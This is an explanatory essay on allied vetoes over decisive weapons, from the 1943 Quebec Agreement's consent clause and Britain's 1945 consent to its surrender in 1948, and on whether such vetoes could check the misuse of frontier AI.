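# Allied vetoes over decisive weapons, from the 1943 Quebec Agreement to NATO nuclear sharing, and whether they could work for frontier AI

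## What is an allied veto over a weapon, and when does it bind?

A state has a veto over an ally's weapon when it can forbid the ally to use it. The clearest historical case is the atomic bomb. In 1943 the United States promised Britain, its partner in the wartime research, that it would not use the bomb against any third country without British consent. That right ended in January 1948. American allies later got weaker or narrower arrangements: promises to consult them, a say over the use of bases on their soil, missiles that took two nations to launch, and a part in NATO's planning for nuclear war.

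The state that owns the weapon is the owner state, and an ally that has or wants a say over it is a partner state. A partner that lets the owner station weapons or forces on its territory is also a host state. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey now host American nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026).

People who study frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) are interested in these cases because they worry that a few insiders in one company or government could gain control of such a system and misuse it, even against their own democracy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that including several allied governments in a project would make it less likely that one decision-maker would take a very risky decision alone. States have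 already tried something similar with nuclear weapons.

### Warheads, delivery systems and custody

In everyday use, "a nuclear weapon" can mean both a warhead and its delivery system, which different countries can control. The warhead is the part that explodes, and the delivery system carries it to the target. The US Department of Defense's *Glossary* includes in "delivery system" both the platform, such as a submarine, and the vehicle it launches, such as a missile. An ally can therefore own the aircraft and train the pilot without having a warhead of its own.

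Custody means physically holding and guarding the warhead. In May 1948 a military committee proposed a definition to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that then held the American stockpile. According to the US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the custodian was to account for the weapons and their components, protect them in storage, inspect them, repair them where it could, and make them available for training and scientific study. The listed duties did not include launching the weapons or deciding to launch them.

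One organisation can also have formal custody of a weapon while another maintains or operates it. At one storage site around 1950, code-named Baker, the Commission had custody but only eleven staff, and some 500 military personnel did most of the guarding, inspection and maintenance. The split was clearer in American air defence. In January 1969 the National Guard manned more than half of the active air defence units in the continental United States, but its crews could not have custody of the nuclear warheads on their own Nike Hercules missiles because they were not Defense Department employees. A separate detachment at each site controlled access to the arming plug, a removable part without which the warhead could not detonate.

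The definition became harder to apply once the warhead and carrier were together. In 1960, Washington was divided over who possessed an American bomb fixed to an allied aircraft. Senator Anderson held that loading the bomb already made custody joint. Congressman Holifield thought American possession lasted while the aircraft was under guard on the ground and ended at takeoff. The State and Defense Departments disagreed with both men. The Defense Department held that the United States kept possession as long as an American custodian controlled some step needed to use the weapon. Congress disliked this legalistic argument, but it is useful for understanding vetoes. If possession can consist in the power to withhold one necessary step, a partner state might hold such a power too.

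### Consent, consultation and the refusal to share

If the owner needs the partner's consent, the partner can forbid the act by refusing. Under consultation, the owner asks for the partner's view and then decides for itself. A right to be informed is weaker still, since the owner can satisfy it by telephoning the partner after the bombers have taken off.

An ally without a right of consent may still have influence. Belfield, sketching an American-led AI project with allied members, thinks the members probably wouldn't decide by vote or consensus. He expects that Washington would notify and consult them before making the decision, and would stay within what most of them could accept because they could otherwise withdraw. The threat of withdrawal may well restrain a government over the years. It does much less to prevent a single quick and irreversible act, because an ally that withdrew in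 protest would do so after the act.

A veto also differs from an owner's refusal to share its weapon, although both let one ally stop another. When an American custodian keeps the arming plug of a warhead intended for an allied missile, the United States can stop the ally from firing. The ally gains no power to stop the United States, which has other warheads and missiles. American law long supported this refusal to share. Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 prohibited anyone, including foreign governments, from possessing an American atomic weapon. A dual key requires two states to each take a physical step before a weapon can launch, so either state can stop the other, but only from launching weapons under that arrangement.

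The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 complicates any offer of a veto. Under Article I, states with nuclear weapons agree not to transfer the weapons, "or control over such weapons", to any recipient. Hood finds that the treaty doesn't settle whether a say in nuclear decisions amounts to control. One dictionary sense of control she considers is "restraining or directing influence", and a veto only restrains, since its holder can never cause the weapon's use. If restraint is enough for control, giving a non-nuclear ally a true veto looks more like a breach of the treaty than giving it a seat in a planning group does. An owner state that already prefers to offer consultation therefore has a respectable legal reason for doing so.

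### What a veto can rest on

The simplest basis for a veto is a written promise. In the *Quebec Agreement* of 1943, the American and British governments each promised to get the other's consent before using the bomb on third parties. A physical key relies less on the owner's good faith. American Thor missiles in Britain had a two-key system, so neither country could properly launch one by itself.

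A partner that controls territory can veto what a weapon's owner does from it. Spain did so in March 2026, when it refused to let American forces fly missions for the war on Iran from Rota and Morón, bases they have used since 1953. The United States moved more than a dozen refuelling aircraft elsewhere, according to OPB's *A rift between Spain and Trump widens over Spanish opposition to the Iran war* (2026), and the war continued.

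A partner may also control a supply that the owner needs. Belfield's example is the advanced chips used to train frontier AI. Much of the supply chain runs through firms in allied countries, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, and he argues that allies who withheld these resources would at least slow an American project that excluded them. But he calls an allied project without the United States very much a second-best, and he doubts that East Asian allies, who rely on American protection against China, could hold out if Washington threatened to withdraw it. Timing also limits a supply veto. A state that withholds uranium can prevent the next bomb but can't stop the owner from using finished ones, and much the same is true of withholding chips after an AI system has been trained.

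### Four tests

How much any of these vetoes is worth depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Notice: does the partner learn of the intended use in time to object?
2. Recognition: does the owner accept the partner's refusal as binding?
3. Physical power: can the partner stop the act if the owner ignores the refusal?
4. Cost: what would the owner lose by overriding the veto, or by cancelling it?

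An ally can veto an attack only if it has notice of it. Belfield recalls that the American government paid for part of the Manhattan Project, its wartime atomic bomb programme, through an account hidden from the Cabinet, the Vice President and Congress. An ally shut out in the same way would learn of an attack from the news. The Washington Times (2026), relaying a report in The Times of London, described long-standing agreements that address this problem by allowing American forces to use British bases only for operations that London has agreed to in advance.

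Those terms were tested in 2026, when the British government at first refused to let the United States use its bases for the war with Iran, according to Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026). American and Israeli forces still attacked on 28 February. On 1 March the prime minister, Keir Starmer, accepted an American request to use the bases for defensive strikes on Iranian missiles in depots or on launchers, Reuters (2026) reported. Washington's decision to ask again is fair evidence that it considered the refusal binding for those bases. It is less clear whether Britain could enforce the limit it had set. Chatham House thought the distinction between defending allies and joining the war might be unrealistic once aircraft were in the theatre. In July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, renewed the permission, again on the basis that the strikes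 were defensive, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*.

A veto can go unrecognized even when the text granting it is clear. Belfield writes that the United States gave its allies no part in decisions about the wartime bomb. That is hard to reconcile with the consent clause in the 1943 Quebec Agreement, unless the clause mattered little in practice.

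An allied refusal that the weapon's owner respects is worth something, but it is weaker than one the owner cannot get around. Donald Trump said of the Spanish bases, which Fortune (2026) notes are under Spanish command, "We could just fly in and use it," and he may have been right. The US Department of Defense set out a good standard for the stronger kind of refusal when it reviewed the safeguards on warheads kept near allied forces. Taking a warhead without authority should require "an act of force as well as a breach of international agreement". The officials had allies in mind as the possible takers. A partner state that wanted a dependable veto would ask for the same protection against the owner on every weapon, since a lock on one missile does not stop the owner from using another.

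### When the owner keeps its word

The owner's loss from breaking a veto matters most in the end, because a determined enough owner state can break a promise, seize a key, fly from other bases or find another supplier, and no court will stop it. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) analyses bargains that last only while each party believes itself better off inside than outside. No third party rules on violations or sets damages. The injured side's only remedy is to end the agreement once it discovers the breach, so a party tempted to cheat weighs its gain from cheating against the future benefits it would lose. An owner therefore honours a veto while it would lose more by breaking it than it would gain by acting alone.

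Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that a partner's materials, scientists and bases are worth 10 units a year to the owner, and that living with the veto costs the owner 2 units a year in delay and bargaining. The arrangement then brings the owner 8 units a year. It expects the partnership to last ten more years and, to keep things simple, it values a distant year as highly as the next one. Acting alone would gain it 50. The comparison is

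10 × (10 − 2) = 80 > 50

and the owner keeps its word. Now let the partner's contribution fall to 6 units a year, perhaps because the owner has found its own uranium or trained its own experts:

10 × (6 − 2) = 40 < 50

The owner now does better by breaking the veto, only because the partner has become less useful. The promise is the same, and the temptation to break it is no greater. The turning point comes when the partner's contribution drops to 7.

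A shorter future has the same effect. At the original contribution of 10, a partnership with six years left is worth 48 to the owner, again less than 50, so an alliance made for a war stops restraining the owner as the war nears its end. (Telser's epigraph is Machiavelli's advice that a ruler need not keep faith when "the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist".) Secrecy also weakens the veto, because an owner that puts the chance of discovery at one half expects to lose 40 instead of 80. No government could hide the atomic bombing of a city, but one might use an AI system against its opponents for a long time before an ally noticed.

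A partner can be punished for using its veto. Trump responded to Spain's refusal by threatening to end trade with the country (Hussein and Naishadham, 2026, *Trump threatens Spain with trade war after it refuses to roll over*). The European Commission said it was ready to protect the European Union's interests, so punishing Spain risked a dispute with the whole bloc, which presumably made refusing easier. A partner without such backing may consent to things it would rather forbid, even though it still has a veto on paper.

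The historical evidence on alliances fits the cost condition fairly well. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that states fulfilled about 75 percent of the alliance commitments they made between 1816 and 1944. Breaches were more likely when a state's power or its way of making policy had changed since the alliance began. Major powers and non-democratic states also broke their commitments more often, which Leeds attributes to the milder consequences they face. Her data cover alliance commitments in war, so the 75 percent figure doesn't estimate how often a state would respect a veto. But the owner of a decisive new weapon is usually a major power whose strength has just grown, and both traits make it more likely than most states to break an old promise. In the American case, only democracy makes a breach less likely.

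## What did Britain's right of consent of 1943 mean, and did it matter in 1945?

Britain obtained its right of consent after losing its early lead in atomic research. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a six-page memorandum on how to make an atomic bomb. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, credits the memorandum with letting British and American scientists talk as equals. Britain's MAUD committee then concluded that a uranium bomb was practical and might be ready by the end of 1943. Its report spurred President Roosevelt's science advisers into action, according to Kimball (2007) in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*, and in October 1941 Roosevelt suggested to Prime Minister Winston Churchill that they correspond on the subject.

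The British had worked out how to make an atomic bomb, but Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of their project, warned Churchill that wartime Britain could not build the plants to make its explosive material, according to Brown's history of US-British nuclear cooperation. In June 1942 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to share atomic information without restriction, but they put nothing in writing. Kimball notes that the Americans who ran the project could therefore be unaware of the policy, or pretend to be.

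### How the bargain arose

Some of those Americans wanted to leave the British out. James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the project, explained why in a December 1942 letter to Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012) reproduces the letter. Conant doubted that the two countries could share research freely while restricting development, because "the line between research and development is nebulous" and the same people often did both. That month, in *Present Status and Future Program*, Bush (1942) asked for clear instructions on exchanges with the British. He told the White House that his rule was to give information to people "who need it and can use it now" for the war. Under that rule, a country that couldn't build the plants in wartime had little claim to know how they worked.

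On 16 February 1943 Churchill complained to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, that the American War Department wanted news of British experiments while "refusing altogether any information about theirs" (*Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*). Two months later Hopkins promised Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, a full telegram by the following Monday (Hopkins, 1943, *The President's Special Assistant (Hopkins) to the British Foreign Secretary (Eden)*). The editors of the American documents presume that he never sent it.

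Churchill arrived in Washington in May with studies of an independent British bomb project, and Roosevelt reluctantly agreed to honour his earlier promises, but nothing changed for two more months. The Office of the Historian's *List of papers*, an index to the State Department's published documents, gives the dates that follow. On 20 July Hopkins advised Roosevelt to keep his word, and Roosevelt told Bush to renew the full exchange. On 22 July Churchill discussed the matter in London with Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war. OSTI's *International Control* gives Churchill's main argument, which he also put to Bush, as the risk that Germany or Russia might otherwise be first to get a weapon it could use for international blackmail. A week later he sent Stimson a draft agreement. On 30 July Conant was still objecting to a complete exchange. Anderson then crossed the Atlantic to settle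 the details with Bush, and Churchill and Roosevelt signed the agreement at Quebec on 19 August.

The consent clause probably came from Churchill's side. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush recalled that he and Anderson had worked from a paper by Churchill that combined information exchange with political and post-war matters. Bush had advised Roosevelt only on the exchange, and had said so. He remembered that Stimson had advised Roosevelt strongly on certain points, but he suspected that the president had signed "without full advice in regard to some of the political clauses". If he was right, the United States gave Britain a veto over its most powerful weapon while its experts were focused on access to laboratories.

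### The five articles

In the first article of the *Quebec Agreement*, Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other. As wartime allies, they gave up little by promising this. The promise mattered more to Britain, which would probably be the only one of the two without a bomb for some years.

In the second article, the consent clause, the two countries agreed "that we will not use it against third parties without each other's consent". The wording is symmetrical, so Britain would have needed American consent to use a bomb of its own. But the large plants were going up in America, and according to the preamble, building them in both countries would waste wartime resources. In practice only Britain gained a say over a real weapon, because Britain had no bomb.

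Under the third article, neither government could pass atomic information to anyone else unless both agreed. The Americans had reason to want this. Hymans (2009) points out in *Britain and Hiroshima* that Britain's alliance with the Soviet Union included a very liberal agreement on sharing technology, and that French scientists who held important atomic patents were working in the British team. Churchill also wanted the restriction, because it kept the partnership to two countries. In early 1945 he used it against his own colleagues, Anderson and Eden, when he refused to offer liberated France some assurance of fair treatment as they had pressed him to do.

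In return for these gains, Churchill disclaimed, in the fourth article, any interest in post-war industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the president considered fair. Kimball, citing the historian Robin Edmonds, reports an American suspicion that the British hoped to profit cheaply from an enormous American investment. The article addressed that suspicion but did little to ease Britain's own suspicion that the Americans wanted a monopoly.

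The fifth article restored the exchange of information at three levels. Members of a new joint committee and their immediate technical advisers would exchange everything. Scientists doing research and development would exchange information fully with colleagues in the same part of the field. For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the committee would approve arrangements case by case. Britain therefore regained access to the scientific research, while the Americans kept considerable control over the industrial knowledge that Conant had most wanted to protect.

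### What the consent clause left out

The clause is one line long. It does not specify who should ask for consent, how long before an attack, or in what form the other government should answer. It also does not specify whether consent covers one target, one bomb or a whole campaign, or what happens if one side thinks the other's refusal is unreasonable. The nearest thing to a procedure is in the fifth article, which made the joint committee responsible for settling questions about what the agreement meant.

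It also has no end date. The preamble speaks of safety "in the present War", but the two leaders did not write that the promises would stop when the war did. An American official, Arneson, could still argue later that they had, holding in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that the agreement's sole object had been to finish the weapon quickly for that war. The two governments replaced the agreement in January 1948. Because the clause covers only "third parties", it also left each government free to use the weapon at home. This gap would matter for AI, though it hardly matters for an atomic bomb.

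Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement in secret, under the single word "Approved". Congress did not vote on it and, according to Kimball, did not learn of it until 1947. Secrecy was unavoidable in 1943, but it made the promise fragile. The legislators who wrote the post-war atomic law did not know that the United States had given Britain a say over the bomb, and a president could have disregarded the promise without public embarrassment.

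### The Combined Policy Committee and Canada's seat

The joint committee, the Combined Policy Committee, sat in Washington. Its American members were Stimson, Bush and Conant. Britain appointed Field Marshal Sir John Dill and Colonel J. J. Llewellin, and C. D. Howe, a government minister, sat for Canada. The committee was to agree on a programme of work for the two countries, keep the project under review, allocate scarce materials and equipment, and interpret the agreement. It acted "subject to the control of the respective Governments", and the agreement has no voting rule. The American members could not outvote Britain on the use of the bomb, because the right of consent belonged to the British government, not to its two representatives on the committee.

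Canada had a seat on the Combined Policy Committee but no right of consent. It did not sign the agreement, and "each other's consent" refers to the two governments that did. Kimball calls Canada's role pro forma and attributes it to Canada's uranium, though a supplier of an essential material might have asked for more. The seat gave Canada a form of notice, since its representative was present when the others recorded their consent.

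### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

Roosevelt and Churchill first agreed on a possible target in September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. They initialled a short note of what they had decided, which Atomic Archive reproduces in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). Tube Alloys was the British code name for the bomb project. When a bomb was ready, it "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", who would be warned that the bombardment would continue until they surrendered. The leaders also agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both governments chose to end it. They rejected the idea of telling the world about the project to reach an international agreement on the bomb's control and use.

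"Might perhaps" is too tentative to count as British consent. The wording left the decision open and did not settle how the two governments would make it. Roosevelt seems to have taken the partnership very seriously. After a conversation with him a few days later, Bush wrote in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) that the president apparently wanted the two countries to use the bomb "jointly or not at all" after the war. Roosevelt also asked Bush whether to drop the bomb on Japan or only to test it in America and use it as a threat. Bush said the question could wait, and Roosevelt agreed.

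Few other Americans knew what Roosevelt had promised. Bush's later *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944) records that he and Stimson were both troubled that Roosevelt had been making atomic arrangements with Churchill without involving his own advisers. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the officials who now had to deal with the bomb had no authenticated copy of the aide-mémoire. Stimson asked the British for one, and Churchill eventually sent him a photograph, which came out by air with a trusted officer (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*).

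### Nine weeks to a yes

On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, by then Britain's military representative on the Combined Policy Committee, told London that the Americans would soon need to know British views on using the bomb. Hymans reconstructs what happened next from the British files. Anderson sent a first reply and asked Churchill for comments on 2 May. Churchill answered briefly on 21 May, and Anderson drafted instructions for Wilson the same day. Churchill returned the draft with small changes on 18 June. Wilson asked for final confirmation on 28 June, and Churchill initialled Wilson's note on 1 July.

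The papers were thus waiting for Churchill for about seven of the nine weeks. In that time he and Anderson discussed the proper form for consent, since the clause did not prescribe one, but not whether to consent. They decided that Wilson would announce the government's agreement to the committee, which would record it.

Wilson gave Britain's consent at the Pentagon on 4 July 1945. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945), he said his government concurred in the use of the weapon against Japan, and added that Churchill might want to discuss it with President Truman at their coming meeting in Germany. The committee, with Stimson in the chair and Howe representing Canada, "took note" that the two governments had agreed. The minutes contain no conditions about targets, warnings or the number of bombs. Hymans reads them as blanket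 consent covering Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further Japanese targets the Americans might choose.

Britain gave this consent twelve days before the first atomic bomb test and shortly before a change of government. Clement Attlee replaced Churchill as prime minister in late July, when by his own account he knew "absolutely nothing" about the weapon. He was in office when the bombs were dropped, but because the consent was open-ended, he had no decision to make.

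### Why British leaders did not debate the bomb

Churchill wrote in his memoirs that there was never a moment's discussion about whether to use the bomb. Hymans calls this disingenuous, because Churchill had prevented the discussion. Only a handful of people in Britain knew enough to have an opinion. When Anderson asked Churchill in March 1944 to inform the War Cabinet, the service ministers and the chiefs of staff about the project, Churchill wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?"

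Several of those who did know were worried. Anderson warned in a memorandum that the world would have either international control of atomic energy or, before long, an arms race with the Soviet Union. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, and Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, supported him. They thought a sudden wartime attack would make it harder to reach an agreement with Moscow, so control had to be addressed before the bomb was used. After Churchill turned Anderson down twice, they sent the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who shared their view and whose reputation might impress Churchill. Churchill spent much of the half-hour meeting talking to Cherwell about other things. "He scolded us like two schoolboys," Bohr said later. The group then helped Bohr reach Roosevelt, who appeared sympathetic, but the Hyde Park aide-mémoire ended the attempt and called for enquiries into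 Bohr's activities.

Historians disagree about Churchill's reasons. The British official historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing thought that Britain was too weak in the Pacific war to do more than endorse American wishes, and that it hoped its good behaviour would earn atomic cooperation after the war. Others, such as Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein, argue that Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Hymans argues that Churchill saw the joint project as a step towards a permanent union of the two countries, and had little idea that the bomb would change international politics.

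The best evidence for Hymans's view is that Churchill seems to have grasped the bomb's importance only on 22 July, when he read the full report of the American test, nearly three weeks after he had consented. He then dropped his long-standing objection to telling the Russians about the bomb. His slowness over Wilson's messages also supports Hymans's view, though less than Hymans supposes. Between May and July Germany surrendered, the British wartime coalition broke up and Churchill fought a general election, any of which could have delayed his paperwork.

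Churchill's behaviour at Potsdam is harder to interpret. Over lunch with Truman on 18 July 1945, he suggested softening the demand for Japan's unconditional surrender, which Hymans takes as a sign that he did not consider Britain powerless in the Pacific. But Churchill's notes of the conversation, quoted in an *Editor's Note* from the Office of the Historian, show that he was careful to avoid any hint that Britain wanted to stop fighting Japan before the Americans did. This suggests that he thought he could advise but had better not object, which is close to how Ehrman and Gowing describe him. Their explanation and Hymans's may both be partly right, in that Churchill saw little to object to and would have been slow to object if he had seen more.

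### Was consent a formality?

Much of the evidence suggests that Britain's right of consent made little difference in 1945. Truman wrote in his memoirs that the final decision on where and when to use the bomb "was up to me", in a passage reprinted in an Office of the Historian *Editor's Note*. He mentioned that Churchill and his own military advisers had favoured using it, but did not say he had needed Churchill's permission. Cherwell told Churchill in March 1945 that he did not believe Britain could intervene in the American debate at that point. Halifax went to Stimson on his own initiative and raised the possibility of giving the Japanese 48 hours' warning, but the Americans gave no such warning.

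However, the Americans did ask for Britain's consent, which suggests that they did not consider the promise empty. Wilson's first message went to London fourteen weeks before Hiroshima, and the secretary of war chaired the committee that recorded the answer. The State Department's editors, annotating the committee's minute years later, wrote that the Quebec Agreement required British concurrence. The Americans treated the clause on sharing information similarly. Truman asked Churchill at Potsdam how and when to tell Stalin about the bomb, and Churchill noted that "on behalf of His Majesty's Government" he did not resist the disclosure.

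Britain's consent in 1945 was therefore a real legal step, but it changed nothing. By the tests set out earlier, Britain had ample notice, and the Americans recognized its right at least enough to ask. But Britain could not physically stop the attack, because Americans held the bombs and the aircraft. A British scientist and a British officer travelled to Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers left, and later flew as witnesses in the observation plane behind the one that bombed Nagasaki.

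The evidence doesn't show whether the Americans would have ignored a British refusal. Churchill had given them every reason to expect Britain's agreement, so they had no need to reveal what they would do without it. The case shows only that the state that owned the weapon was willing to ask for consent when it had little to lose by asking.

### What a refusal could have achieved

Hymans finds it hard to imagine that Britain could simply have vetoed a determined American decision to use the bomb, and he is surely right. By July 1945 Britain's scientists had done their work and the weapon was nearly ready. Britain still had some control over uranium, because the two countries had set up a joint trust in 1944 to buy up the world's supplies, but withholding ore could only have affected later bombs.

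Britain also had far more to lose from a dispute than the United States did. At the same lunch on 18 July, Churchill told Truman that the war had left Britain with an external debt of £3,000 million and that it would need help to recover. Britain wanted atomic cooperation to continue, too. For Truman, overriding a British refusal would have meant angering an ally and breaking a promise that almost nobody in America knew about, at a time when he expected the bomb to shorten a war that was killing Americans every day.

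Conditional consent looks more promising than refusal. Britain could have consented on condition that the Allies warn Japan first, or tell the Soviet Union more beforehand. It could have cited the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, in which Roosevelt had accepted that the Japanese should get some warning. However, the text refers to the bombing being repeated, so it can be read as applying only after the first attack. Stimson was already worried that silence towards Stalin would harm relations between the Allies. At the 4 July meeting he said he had advised Truman to tell Stalin about the weapon if the mood at Potsdam was good. A British condition would have strengthened a view already held in Truman's cabinet, and the Americans could have met it much more easily than they could have given up the attack. It still might not have saved Hiroshima, because Japan might have ignored the warning or the Americans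 might have refused to give one.

Britain probably had a better chance of influencing how the bomb was used in 1944 than in 1945. Hymans argues that in the spring and summer of 1944 American thinking about the bomb was still unformed and British influence still considerable. As late as that September, Roosevelt was wondering aloud whether to use the weapon at all. Anderson and his colleagues wanted to develop a case for international control and win over Americans who were inclined to agree, and they accepted that this might limit how the Allies could use the bomb against Japan. They may have overrated their influence, but they knew both the project and the Americans well. They hoped to persuade the Americans early, and none of them meant to force a confrontation by refusing consent.

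## Why did Britain give up its veto in January 1948?

Britain gave up its right of consent in a negotiation that was mostly about uranium and technical information. The Americans were short of uranium, and a large stock was stored in Britain. American law had largely cut off help to the British atomic programme, and the British wanted it restored. Two powerful senators had also discovered the consent clause and insisted that it be removed.

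### From partnership to the McMahon Act

Clement Attlee went to Washington in November 1945 to settle what would follow the wartime agreements. On 16 November he, Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy and asked the Combined Policy Committee to work out the details. The committee expected to replace the Quebec Agreement entirely, and in December Robert Patterson, the American secretary of war, told its British members that the new document would do so, according to minutes published by the Office of the Historian. The consent clause was therefore open to renegotiation two years before it ended.

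The committee never finished the new document. Arneson recounts that the American members worried about Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, which requires states to register their agreements. Publishing a three-nation atomic pact might have wrecked the talks on international control. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, a bomb material, and the Americans doubted that they should help put such plants in a country so exposed to attack. In April 1946 the British suggested recording the terms in the committee's minutes instead of signing an agreement. The Americans and the Canadian member refused, because even terms recorded in the minutes would change the basis of cooperation and have to be reported.

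Attlee then complained to Truman by telegram. He argued that Britain had voluntarily given up atomic work at home during the war and was now entitled to information that would speed up its programme. He added that the Americans seemed much more willing to cooperate over raw materials, which benefited the United States, than in areas that would benefit Britain. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic scientific information. He said nobody had told him that it might oblige the United States to help design and build plutonium plants, and he had not signed on that understanding.

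Both men had a case. The Quebec Agreement had applied almost the same phrase, "full and effective interchange", only to scientific research, not to large plants. But the 1945 memorandum applied the phrase to the whole field of atomic energy, and the Americans' own draft of the new agreement had offered each country the information it needed for its programme.

Congress settled the dispute in August 1946 by passing the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, explains that Section 10 of the Act created a legal category called Restricted Data for information about atomic weapons, the materials for them and the use of those materials to produce power. The Commission had to control this information to "assure the common defense and security". It could not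 exchange information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other nation until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

McMahon did not know about the Quebec Agreement when he wrote the law. Churchill told the House of Commons in 1954 that he had later shown McMahon the text, and that the senator had immediately replied that Congress would never have passed the Act if he and his colleagues had known of it (Hansard (1954)). Churchill was describing a private conversation with a man who had since died, but McMahon had also complained in public that nobody had told his committee about the wartime agreements.

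In *Dissenting Visions*, Roitto (2015) argues that the British government shared some of the blame for the breakdown. It wanted secret cooperation that would lead to a British bomb, but repeated questions from members of Parliament about atomic policy limited what it could do. Roitto also thinks the Americans used the issue to strengthen their own position in the post-war world.

The McMahon Act of August 1946 did not cancel the consent clause, so Britain still had a formal veto. The Act restricted technical information, so the Americans could not lawfully tell Britain how to build the bomb, but they could have asked for its agreement to an attack without revealing any such information.

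### What Congress learned in 1947

American officials first asked to drop the clause before Congress knew the clause existed. Early in 1947 Roger Makins, a British diplomat, proposed two ways round the McMahon Act to Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. Acheson rejected both, then asked what Makins thought of removing the requirement of mutual consent. Hewlett and Duncan record that Makins saw no objection, as long as the change was part of a larger settlement.

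The law required the Commission to tell Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised it, about the arrangements for buying uranium. On 5 May 1947 it told the committee that American plants depended on ore from the Belgian Congo and that half of this ore was going to Britain. Senator Tom Connally was astonished to learn that the British knew how to make the bomb. A week later Acheson told the committee that neither country could use the bomb without the other's consent.

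Two Republicans took the news especially badly. Bourke Hickenlooper chaired the Joint Committee. Arthur Vandenberg chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose support the administration needed for the Marshall Plan, its programme of aid to rebuild Europe. They pressed Truman and his secretaries to act and suggested that Britain surrender its Congo ore in return for financial help. In August Hickenlooper wrote to George Marshall, the secretary of state, that "the present agreement, in view of all the circumstances, is intolerable".

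On 16 November the two senators met James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, and Robert Lovett, who had succeeded Acheson. According to *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*, Lovett explained that the clause came partly from a British fear of reprisals if the United States used the bomb in a European war. He wanted to scrap the clause and any other embarrassing arrangements, move most of Britain's uranium to Canada, and get all three countries to look for more ore. Forrestal's memorandum wrongly describes the clause as requiring Canada's consent too, so even the secretary of defense seems to have had only a rough idea of what his country had promised.

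Vandenberg asked whether he could tell the Senate that America would get strategic materials in return for its aid. He was satisfied with Lovett's plan, but warned that he would be "constrained to propose conditions in the long-term aid to England" if Lovett failed. Ten days later he said he would accept no arrangement that obliged the United States even to consult another nation before using the bomb, so replacing the right of consent with a right of consultation would not have satisfied him.

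### Uranium against know-how

The United States had the money, plants and experience to build bombs, but not enough uranium. Under an interim deal of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally. Britain had no large reactors yet, so it stockpiled its half, and by late 1947 it had about 3,200 tons. The Commission's staff calculated that without this stock and Britain's share of the Congo ore, the American plants could run at only a fraction of their capacity.

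American military leaders also disliked having the ore in Britain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assumed Britain would be an ally in the next war, but they thought atomic plants there would be too close to the enemy. Hickenlooper worried that Britain might barter or surrender its uranium in a crisis. Britain had influence in Belgium, which controlled the Congo mines, and in South Africa, the most likely large source of uranium in the future. Lovett told the senators that Britain was in a strong bargaining position.

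His officials argued about whether to use Marshall aid to put pressure on Britain. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, warned that news of a trade of aid for ore could cause an outcry that destroyed both. At a meeting recorded in the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), Lovett objected that no British government could be expected to give up such an important asset for a sum that would do little to ease its financial crisis. The group agreed to keep uranium and aid separate.

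Deciding what to offer in return was harder because of Section 10. The Commission's lawyers thought they could justify some exchanges with Britain if these improved American security. The State Department was willing to ask Congress to change the law, but David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, was not, because he feared a new debate would endanger civilian control of atomic energy. So the Americans opened the talks without having settled how much they could offer.

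When the Combined Policy Committee met on 10 December, Lovett told the British and Canadians that he had brought the talks forward to keep the subject out of Congress's debate on European aid. Sir Gordon Munro, for Britain, asked what would happen to the wartime agreements. Lovett thought the governments should set aside all but the parts that were still useful (minutes published by the Office of the Historian). Hewlett and Duncan write that this did not surprise the British and Canadians.

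According to *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), the British delegates had arrived with Cabinet instructions not to ship "a single pound" of the uranium stockpile. The Americans wanted all of the Congo's output for 1948 and 1949 and a good part of the British stock. Makins and Munro had authority to discuss little beyond the 1948 output, so after two days of increasingly complicated calculations they returned to London to explain the proposal in person, and the Cabinet gave way. Lovett believed that the Canadians had quietly argued the American side there.

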